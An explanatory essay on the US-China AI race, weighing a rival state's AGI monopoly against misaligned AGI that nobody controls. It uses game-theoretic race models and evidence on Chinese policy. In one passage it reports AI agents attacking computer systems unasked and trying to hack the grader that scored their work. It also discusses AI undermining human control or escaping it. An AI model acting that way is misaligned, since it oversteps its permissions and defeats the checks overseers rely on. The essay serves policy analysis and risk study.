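# The AI race between states: a rival's monopoly on AGI compared with misaligned AGI in anyone's hands

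## What exactly is being compared?

The AI race between states is the competition, mainly between the United States and China, to build the most capable artificial intelligence first. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. If a government slows its own developers to give them time for safety work, a rival state may get AGI first and use it to dominate everyone else. But hurrying them may make it more likely that somebody, at home or abroad, builds an AGI that nobody controls.

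In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress in AI. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI would forgo its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast would be reckless. The next day, President Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there "because whoever wins AI wins". He also said that winning would itself help address the risks, according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026). If true, this would leave little of the dilemma Amodei described, but otherwise a country could win the race and still suffer a catastrophe from misaligned AGI.

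### The terms

Definitions of AGI differ. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reserves the term for systems that match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires only most tasks, and mentions that a few people think AGI has already arrived. People could therefore disagree about whether a state had reached AGI first. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, perhaps as far ahead of humans, in Rendall and colleagues' comparison, as humans are of frogs or fieldmice. People often conflate AGI and ASI because AGI could do AI research, and the interval between them might be short if each generation of AI built a better one, a process called recursive self-improvement.

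A rival's AGI is frightening because it could give the rival a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all other states. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term in 2014 for an advantage that would allow "complete world domination". AGI would not necessarily confer that advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it may depend on being many steps ahead of competitors, in which case a lead of one step would achieve little. A rival monopoly, in which one rival state alone has AGI and controls it, therefore makes domination possible but not certain.

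An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend, whether or not it is hostile. Developers train systems with rewards that stand in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn those rewards. Amodei describes a 2026 incident involving the companies OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Loss of control is a more serious condition in which people can no longer correct or stop a misaligned system.

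Specialists have not settled on one definition of loss of control, a problem raised in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). The European Union's code of practice, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers any case where humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which could include temporary losses. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher threshold, requiring that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it.

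Even an irreversible loss of control need not mean extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes lasting outcomes ranging from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity. Some researchers doubt that any of this is likely. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the scenarios as weakly plausible but still recommends that governments keep monitoring for them.

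### Four outcomes

With these terms in hand, the ways a race could end come down to four.

| Outcome | Who controls the AGI? | What it means for one's own state |
|---|---|---|
| Own monopoly | One's own state alone | Possible dominance over others; danger of abuse at home |
| Rival monopoly | The rival state alone | Possible subjection to the rival |
| Several states have AGI | Each state controls its own | No easy domination by anyone; rivalry and the risk of war continue |
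| AGI out of control | Nobody | Harm regardless of who built it, at worst extinction |

The table leaves out the possibility that nobody builds AGI for now. Delay matters a great deal as a policy, but unless states hold off permanently, they still face the same four outcomes.

The outcomes are also not permanent, since a monopoly, whether one's own or a rival's, can turn into AGI out of control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the first AGI might be safe enough and that catastrophic misalignment might arise later, in more powerful systems. The phrase "one's own state" is also imprecise, because particular people would be giving the orders. Rendall and colleagues note that an American monopoly could empower dictators inside the United States.

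### Does the rival control its AGI?

Saying that a rival "has AGI" could mean either of two rows in the table. Under a rival monopoly, the AGI carries out the instructions of the rival's government. With AGI out of control, the rival's engineers built the system, but nobody controls it. News that a Chinese laboratory had reached AGI would fit either case.

Talk of winning and losing the AI race usually assumes that states will control the AI they build. In *The Race to What?*, the commentator Stefan Bauschard (2026) asks Amodei why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI powerful enough to sweep aside manufacturing, energy, alliances and everything else that makes a country strong. The same doubt applies to China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a decisive strategic advantage requires some person or group to remain in charge of the leading systems, so anything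 that raises the risk of losing control also lowers the chance that anyone gains the advantage. In Rendall and colleagues' terms, a state with controlled superintelligence might put itself at the top of a world hierarchy, but a superintelligence that escaped control might take that place instead.

The chance that a rival gets AGI first can be much higher than the chance that it gains a monopoly. A monopoly also requires that the rival keeps control of the AGI and that nobody else catches up, so the three probabilities must be multiplied. If they were, to use made-up figures, 50, 60 and 50 percent, the chance of a monopoly would be 15 percent, less than a third of the chance that the rival gets AGI first. The chance that the rival builds AGI first and loses control of it would be 20 percent (50 percent times 40 percent). With these figures, a person who fears the rival's AGI has more reason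 to fear a loss of control than a monopoly. Other figures would reverse that, so the two outcomes need separate estimates.

### Safer for whom?

"Safer" needs a beneficiary, and the answer can change with the one chosen.

For the losing state, the comparison is between subjection to its rival and a disaster that it shares with everyone. Its government might reasonably see the two as about equally bad, because either could end the state's independence. Its people might not, since most of them would presumably rather live under foreign domination than die. That judgement would change if the monopoly killed or enslaved people on a large scale, or if a loss of control over AGI fell well short of extinction.

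If humanity went extinct, later generations would never exist. A monopoly could harm them through lock-in, in which AI makes a political order too durable for anyone to change later. Someone who cares mainly about the long-run future may therefore see permanent tyranny and the permanent marginalisation of humanity as similar losses, and a monopoly that later generations could undo as a much smaller loss.

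The case for racing mixes such standards. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate two versions of it. A state might race because racing serves its own interest, or because its victory would be better for the world, for example if liberal democracies would be less likely to abuse the power. The second version needs a much stronger premise about how the winner would behave. It also has to count the interests of people whom the first can ignore. Amodei has conceded that the Chinese people would suffer most from AI-enabled repression by their own government, and *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* adds that authoritarian rule at home is not in itself a threat to anyone abroad. Repression inside China would still count against a Chinese monopoly if the standard is the good of everyone, but it would count for little if the standard is American national interest, unless Beijing exported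 it.

### Ranking outcomes and choosing policies

People who agree that out-of-control AGI is worse than a rival's monopoly could still disagree about whether to race, because governments choose policies, which only make some outcomes more likely and others less likely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes the related point that the probability of disaster from AI development isn't fixed, as it would be in a throw of dice, but depends on what people do.

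If the other two outcomes count as harmless, to keep things simple, racing reduces the expected harm only when

(fall in the chance of a rival monopoly) × (harm of a rival monopoly) > (rise in the chance of AGI out of control) × (harm of AGI out of control).

Suppose misaligned AGI is twice as bad as a rival's monopoly, at 100 units of harm against 50. If racing cuts the chance of a rival's monopoly from 30 to 10 percent, it reduces expected harm by 10 units. If it also raises the chance of misaligned AGI from 10 to 15 percent, it adds 5 units, and racing is still the better choice. If it raises that chance to 25 percent instead, it adds 15 units, and racing is the worse choice. Misaligned AGI is the worse outcome in both cases, so the ranking alone doesn't settle whether to race. Likewise, someone who thinks a rival's monopoly is worse should still oppose racing if racing barely makes that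 monopoly less likely.

The rival also chooses whether to race, which complicates the comparison further. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's paper models this choice with payoff tables for two states. In the table that represents the case for racing, each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Only the order of these numbers matters. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, but both do better if neither races than if both do.

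To allow for catastrophic risks, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1. This makes the race worse for both states, but each still does better by racing, since it gets 4 rather than 3 if its rival holds back and 1 rather than 0 if its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then also lower the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may never get its decisive advantage. With both changes, a state gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, but it still does better by racing if its rival races.

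Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set aside the possibility that extinction may be far worse than a rival's dominance. If it is, the payoff of a mutual race might drop below 0, and holding back would be the better choice even against a racing rival. But a rival racing alone can also lose control, so the payoff for the state that held back would have to drop too. The choice then depends on how much holding back lowers the total risk, including any effect on what the rival does. They take no position on whether a state should race if it were certain that its rival would race no matter what, and they regard such certainty as unrealistic.

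### A shared danger and a contest with a winner

A state with a monopoly on AGI would gain power at the others' expense, so each state has a reason to hide its progress and hold the others back. Misaligned AGI would give no state such an advantage, and Rendall and colleagues argue that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligence, because the damage would spread beyond the state that built it. They think states have a reason to give away solutions to the alignment problem, much as the United States, during the Cold War, gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

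But rivals with a common interest in avoiding disaster don't necessarily act on it. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind. Officials who reasoned this way would be putting every country at risk for an advantage that only one could have.

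### Washington, Beijing and everyone else

The main actors are the American and Chinese governments and the companies that build the most advanced systems. Paul Triolo observed in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (Cairo Review, 2025) that these companies are overwhelmingly American and Chinese. The companies also take part in the political argument. Anthropic, for instance, maintains that democracies rather than authoritarian regimes must lead in AI. Analysts disagree about whether China is racing towards AGI.

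For Beijing, the rival monopoly to fear is an American one. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown also asked Washington to stop selling powerful AI chips and chip-making equipment to China, and that the Chinese commerce ministry treated the essay as fresh evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony" in the field. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepts the eventual need for cooperation with China while openly seeking to widen the American lead. The Chinese government has no obvious reason to plan on the assumption, which an American reader may hold, that the two governments' motives are very different. In its version of the table, "own monopoly" and "rival monopoly" change places.

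Most other countries have no prospect of their own monopoly on AGI. They can hope that the state which gets AGI is friendly, or that several states get it, and they bear the risk of AGI getting out of control without deciding how much of that risk to take. Their demands follow from that position. In a foreword to Bengio and colleagues' report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw ties AI safety in the Global South to fair access to data and to compute, the processing power that AI runs on. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* goes further and proposes that the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks should be central to setting testing standards, and that a body with legitimacy beyond any single coalition should have the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems.

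## Is there really a race, and does it speed AI up?

Most arguments about a rival's AGI assume that two governments are racing towards it. American officials and executives have said so for nearly a decade. If they are wrong about China, a Chinese monopoly is less likely than they suppose, and the US gains less protection against one by hurrying. If national rivalry accounts for little of AI's progress, ending the rivalry would not slow that progress much.

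### From a Chinese plan to a "Manhattan Project"

Accounts of the race usually begin in July 2017, when China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The goals, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), were to match the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025 and become the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The State Council called AI a new focus of international competition and noted that the major developed countries already had AI strategies, so Beijing was making its own race argument by pointing to other countries. But the numerical targets were commercial. The plan called for a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030, with AI used in factories, hospitals, farms, cities and national defence. AGI is not among the goals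 for any of the three dates.

DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, written by the plan's translators, describes China's AI plan as vague and grandiose, as such documents typically are, but says it also contains real signals. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) points out that China's big technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets, so the state did not start the industry.

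American defence circles read the plan as a challenge, and executives soon took up the theme. Most of them had something to gain from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article by a co-author of the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, documents these cases among others:

| Who | Argument about China | What they wanted or gained |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI (2017) | China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in government funding |
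| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta (2018) | Limits on such things as facial recognition would put America behind | Lighter regulation |
| Alexandr Wang, Scale AI | China was far outspending America on AI | A bigger military AI budget; a $249 million defence deal in 2022 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI (2024) | The free world's survival was at stake | A trillion-dollar build-out; he then started a fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres |
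| Andreessen Horowitz, investors (2024) | A California safety bill would let China take the lead | Defeat of the bill |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | China could overtake America economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first | Tighter export controls, which also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors |
| Nvidia, chip maker | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Freedom to sell chips abroad |

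One of the intelligence officials who heard Altman's claim later concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch". The AI Now Institute, a research group that criticizes the industry, says the arms-race framing is a critical asset for American AI firms because it brings them government patronage.

None of this shows that the claim about China is false, and some of the people who make it surely believe it. The interests also conflict. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips out of China and Nvidia wants to sell them there, and each presents its own policy as the way for America to win. Under President Biden, worry about AGI itself strengthened the argument. Transformer describes three ideas that became popular in Washington after ChatGPT's release: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate for good. Anyone who accepts all three has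 a reason to fear China, regardless of what Silicon Valley stands to earn.

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a panel that Congress created, repeated Altman's phrase when it recommended to Congress a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defined AGI as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what others call superintelligence. In the USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the commissioners asked for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders ahead of others.

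The same chapter offers little evidence for such urgency. The commissioners found that the United States led in AI models, computing power and advanced chips, and that China was having "mixed success". In their key findings, they listed Chinese military uses of AI and numerous efforts to build advanced models, but no Chinese AGI programme. One commissioner, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States had to move first. Another, Jacob Helberg, an adviser to the chief executive of the defence contractor Palantir, suggested lighter rules for data centres, according to Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China*, which adds that the commission gave no specific funding plans.

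President Trump kept the slogan but changed what winning meant. His adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, and David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. In July 2025 the administration published an AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" on its cover, as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) recounts. A country could win that race without building AGI. By 2026 people used the word "race" both for this contest and for the contest to build AGI. In August 2026 Zuckerberg, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, wrote in favour of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", which would help a country in either one.

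### Is China racing to AGI?

Some Chinese companies say they are trying to build AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described a path to superintelligence with AGI as only an early stage. Alibaba had already committed 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, to AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have also said they want AGI. The government's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, has a line about exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence". That line is hard to interpret because the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and might only mean AI with many uses.

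The rest of Chinese policy seems to focus on applying AI. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, the government's fullest statement of its AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Its most urgent aims are to lift the economy and to cope with an ageing population. China's main planning agency, writing in the *People's Daily*, compared AI to the "steam engine, electricity and the internet", which doesn't suggest that the first country to have it would rule the world. Beijing has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state AGI project on the American model would need.

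Several leading Chinese scientists don't share the American view of how to get to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who directs a Beijing institute devoted to AGI, doubts that ever larger language models will be enough. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computing, argue that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world.

The spending figures are consistent with this. Alibaba's commitment is about $18 billion a year. According to Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, American companies are putting hundreds of billions into data centres, while Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in its funding rounds and stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Rendall and colleagues, who draw on Triolo among others, conclude that China is not obviously talking or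 behaving, at least in public, as though it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's stronger claim, from the 2026 chapter "The most dangerous fiction", that the narrative of China racing to do so is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

"Almost entirely" seems too strong after Wu's speech. It is also unclear how much of China's restraint is a choice. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks that Chinese laboratories have too few advanced chips and too little capital to rely on scale alone, and that spreading AI through industry suits the resources China does have. If she is right, the restraint comes partly from a shortage of chips and capital, and could end once the laboratories have more of both.

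A government that isn't racing to AGI may still refuse to slow down. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, compares the American effort to a sprint and the Chinese one to a marathon. He writes that Beijing takes many of AI's dangers more seriously than Washington does and has built a formal regulatory framework, but doesn't intend to slow down just because Americans fear losing control of their own AI.

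On the public evidence, some Chinese companies want AGI, while the government mainly wants to use AI in the economy, public services and the army. There is no public sign of a crash programme in which the state and these companies pursue AGI together. This makes a Chinese monopoly on AGI less likely than the race argument implies, but a Chinese company could still reach AGI first, and the state could then take an interest.

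### What makes AI advance faster

American AI would be moving quickly even without China. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd adds up the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. It grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 he covers. The growth rate rose partly because Anthropic, which has been growing about tenfold a year compared with OpenAI's three- to fourfold, now makes up a larger share of the total. But more revenue also pays for more compute, which makes better models, which bring in more revenue. In this loop, American labs probably have most to fear from each other.

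AI now also helps speed up its own development. Between August and October 2026, researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts the company's progress on well-specified tasks at about twice its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It tentatively estimates that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

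The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and work without them may be speeding up less. The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at public models could still see one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress. Adding recent internal models raises an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

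Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. Competition is therefore one reason that some of the evidence about how fast AI developers are moving isn't public.

The 80 percent figure is AI's share of the acceleration, not of progress as a whole. Suppose the pace has doubled from 1 to 2. AI's help then accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1, or 40 percent of the current pace. Other changes account for another 10 percent, and the remaining half is the old pace, which people, money and chips produced before AI gave much help.

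Behind a doubling of overall progress there must be a much larger gain in research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works it out roughly as follows. (She works at METR but took no part in the project.)

1. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If compute grows no faster than before, efficiency has to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast as it did for overall progress to double.
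2. Researchers need compute for experiments as well as their own labour to find better methods. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery varies with the square root of labour. Making discoveries 2 to 3 times as fast without extra experiments therefore takes 4 to 9 times the labour.
3. The easiest improvements come first, so after months of faster progress the next ones take more work. Cotra's guess for the present is about 10 times.

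Anthropic's staff, asked informally, estimated the gain from their internal models at about 12 times. Cotra stresses that her figure is very uncertain, and the second step in particular rests on a deliberately simple model. But she thinks that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought these models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

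No comparable estimate exists for national rivalry. Rivalry works mostly through the other causes, by giving companies more money and fewer obstacles. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how companies and investors take bigger risks when senior officials call AI leadership a national priority, because they expect favourable rules and quicker approvals. This may increase investment more than money from Congress does, since that money is slow to arrive. Export controls add to the effect by holding back American firms' strongest competitors, which raises the value of the American firms.

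Even if the US and China ended their rivalry, OpenAI and Anthropic would still compete for customers and use their models to help build the next ones. A truce would not by itself slow the companies, but it would remove one of the main arguments against regulating them, which might matter a great deal.

### Where rivalry changed policy

The clearest evidence of a race is the export controls that the Biden administration imposed on advanced chips and chip-making equipment in October 2022. They would make little sense without a rival, but their direct purpose was to slow China down. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. A national commission under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had warned about China's progress in 2021 and called for a fivefold increase.

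The AI Action Plan of 2025 applies the same reasoning to the domestic economy. Its first line says the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. On that basis, it calls for removing regulatory barriers, approving AI infrastructure faster, discouraging US states from regulating AI and having government agencies buy more AI. Rivalry probably speeds up AI most directly through faster permits, because data centres need land, power and approvals before anyone can train models in them.

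In other cases rivalry served as a justification for something politicians would have done anyway. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. Sacks later said that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had shown how competitive the race was and had proved Trump right. But Transformer notes that DeepSeek released R1 that same day, so its success can hardly have been the reason. Similarly, opponents of California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, warned about China, but when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, his stated objection was that it singled out the largest models without regard to how risky their uses were.

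American policy does not always follow the race argument. The American government has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls, and Rendall and colleagues take its decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China as a sign that it has not consistently raced either.

### The missile gap

A false belief about a race can help start a real one. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence agencies and politicians came to expect that Moscow would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers able to hit the United States, fewer than America had.

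Even after the correction, the Kennedy administration continued the build-up and planned a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Soviet leaders now knew that the Americans were aware of Soviet weakness. They placed shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to make up the difference, and then expanded their long-range force through the rest of the decade. They had other reasons to build missiles, and some kind of arms race would probably have happened anyway. But by responding to a Soviet lead that didn't exist, the United States created an American lead that the Soviets then tried to close.

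Rendall and colleagues say today's lobbying resembles past cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. They warn that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative of a race takes hold. The steps would be much the same as with missiles. American officials would conclude that China is racing, speed up their own companies and cut off China's supply of chips. Chinese officials would then see a rival acting to gain dominance and put more into AGI, which the Americans would take as proof that they had been right about China.

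Parts of this sequence are already visible. The research firm Rhodium Group describes American technology controls and China's response as a snowball effect, in which a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, potentially in the Taiwan Strait. Bauschard cites a warning from the research firm FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed American companies were close to AGI. Samm Sacks, an American China specialist who attended a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, told Transformer that a Chinese participant there complained that the opening line of the AI Action Plan had made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

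Defenders of racing can reply that by the time China's intentions are proven, it may be too late to respond. Kritik Bakis' essay describes a world in which China is not racing, but warns that relying on this is dangerous because China could race in secret. It adds that China would probably start racing overnight if the United States reached superintelligence. A government's intentions can change faster than a rival can build data centres in response. A country that had slowed down because of Beijing's published plans would then regret it, and if Cotra's extrapolation is even roughly right, it would have very little time to notice the mistake.

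The strength of this argument depends on what outsiders could see. Satellites settled whether there was a missile gap because missiles stand on launch pads. A Chinese crash programme would likewise need chips, electricity and very large buildings, and gathering the country's scattered computing power in one place would be hard to hide. But the gains that METR found at Anthropic came largely from better methods and showed up clearly only in unreleased models. American analysts who judged a Chinese laboratory by its published models could miss similar acceleration.

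The risk of discovering late that China is racing is a good reason to watch Chinese laboratories closely and to keep chips, power and research staff ready for a faster pace. It is a weaker reason to develop AI at full speed now, because doing so brings the dangers of haste whether or not China is racing, and gives Beijing a reason to start racing if it hasn't already.

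## Why would competitors take less care?

Rendall and colleagues doubt that developers can race to build AGI without skimping on safety, because AGI is faster and easier to build for those who ignore it. A race would also take time and resources away from alignment research, encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to work on alignment together. Even developers who try to be responsible will probably disagree about what is safe, so the first to go ahead may be the one who worries least.

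How much care competitors give up depends on how close they are in the race, how much they fear each other's victory and what they know. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) puts these factors into a small mathematical model, which several later models extend.

### Capability, safety and enmity

In the model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. They could be companies or states.

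1. Each team has a capability, c, which it cannot change during the race.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. The winner's safety level is also its chance of success. If the winner chose 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

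A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The e stands for "enmity". A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe victory.

Enmity measures how bad a government thinks a rival's monopoly on AGI would be, relative to AGI that nobody controls. A government that finds them equally bad has an enmity of 1. If it thinks the monopoly is half as bad, as in the earlier example with 50 and 100 units of harm, its enmity is 0.5. In the model, enmity also affects how dangerous the race is.

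### Two teams that know the gap

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. The leader chooses safety s. To overtake it, the laggard has to set its own safety below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of just under s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If the laggard stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s and the laggard's expected payoff is (1 − e) × s. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when

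s − Δ > (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s > Δ / e.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety level can be at most the gap between it and the laggard (Δ) divided by enmity (e). Any more care would give the laggard a reason to overtake by taking bigger risks. Safety is capped at 1, so if the gap is larger than the enmity, the leader can be completely safe.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. The laggard could win by cutting its own safety to just below 0.2, but its expected payoff would then be slightly less than 0.2, while letting the leader win is worth half of 0.4, or 0.2. With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. The leader has the same lead in both cases and takes more risk in the second only because its rival would take more.

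An agreement could benefit both sides at enmity 0.5. If the leader could take full precautions and trust the laggard not to overtake, the leader's payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1 and the laggard's from 0.2 to 0.5. At enmity 1, the laggard would get 0 with or without a deal, so it would have no reason to agree. In this model, officials who tell their public that a rival's victory would be as bad as extinction make the race more dangerous and a deal harder to reach.

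These percentages are not forecasts, because the model's units are arbitrary and nobody knows how much speed a developer gains by giving up a given amount of safety. The danger is small if precautions slow teams only a little compared with the differences in capability between them, because the gaps between teams are then usually wide. If capability hardly matters, the teams end up taking no precautions.

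### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also work out the average danger when chance assigns the capabilities. With an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere from 0 to 2 with equal likelihood, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
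| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. A team with four rivals will probably lose anyway, so it gives up less by taking risks, and the best two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability than two teams on their own. But if capabilities vary widely and each team knows only its own, more teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats many others.

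Surprisingly, teams can become less careful when they know more about their capabilities. A team that knows nothing about them assumes it has an average chance of winning, and cutting safety a little improves that chance only a little. Once teams learn their own capabilities, the weak ones have a reason to gamble. When everyone's capability is public, even two strong teams take large risks if they find that they are nearly level. But when enmity is low and capability matters little, public knowledge can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

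Ignorance about a rival has also done harm in the past. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, interpret the missile gap similarly: the United States might not have rushed if the Soviet Union had credibly disclosed its real strength.

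### When luck matters

In the original model, the state with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so that a lead only raises the chance of winning. The rule of gap divided by enmity is then the special case with no luck. When luck matters a lot, a state gains little by sacrificing safety, so it takes more care. Public information is more dangerous than private information only when small leads almost decide the winner. In less decisive races, public information makes the race safer on balance, because states that learn they are far behind tend to stop taking risks.

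Emery-Xu and colleagues think that the atomic bomb project became more decisive as it went on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take, and they invested heavily. They went ahead with the first test in 1945 even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. The team had calculated that this was very unlikely, but some worry remained until the test. If the route to AGI also becomes clearer near the end, developers may take the least care when their systems are most powerful.

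States also take fewer precautions if the loser of the race can cause a disaster too, because each state then gains less from its own precautions. And if democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, a democracy will be less careful when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. The United States might therefore develop AGI less carefully in a race with China than people would expect of a democracy.

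### What changes if states can wait?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once how much care to take. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) instead lets states wait until they understand a technology better. Its results partly reverse the earlier lesson about close races. A laggard that is fairly capable and very hostile to the leader will use a technology it barely understands, because this may be its only chance to win. If it catches up, it can compete with a better-understood version, and the danger to both sides falls. A laggard that is far behind or less hostile tends to hold off, so a large lead can be safe. If this kind of laggard catches up, the danger grows.

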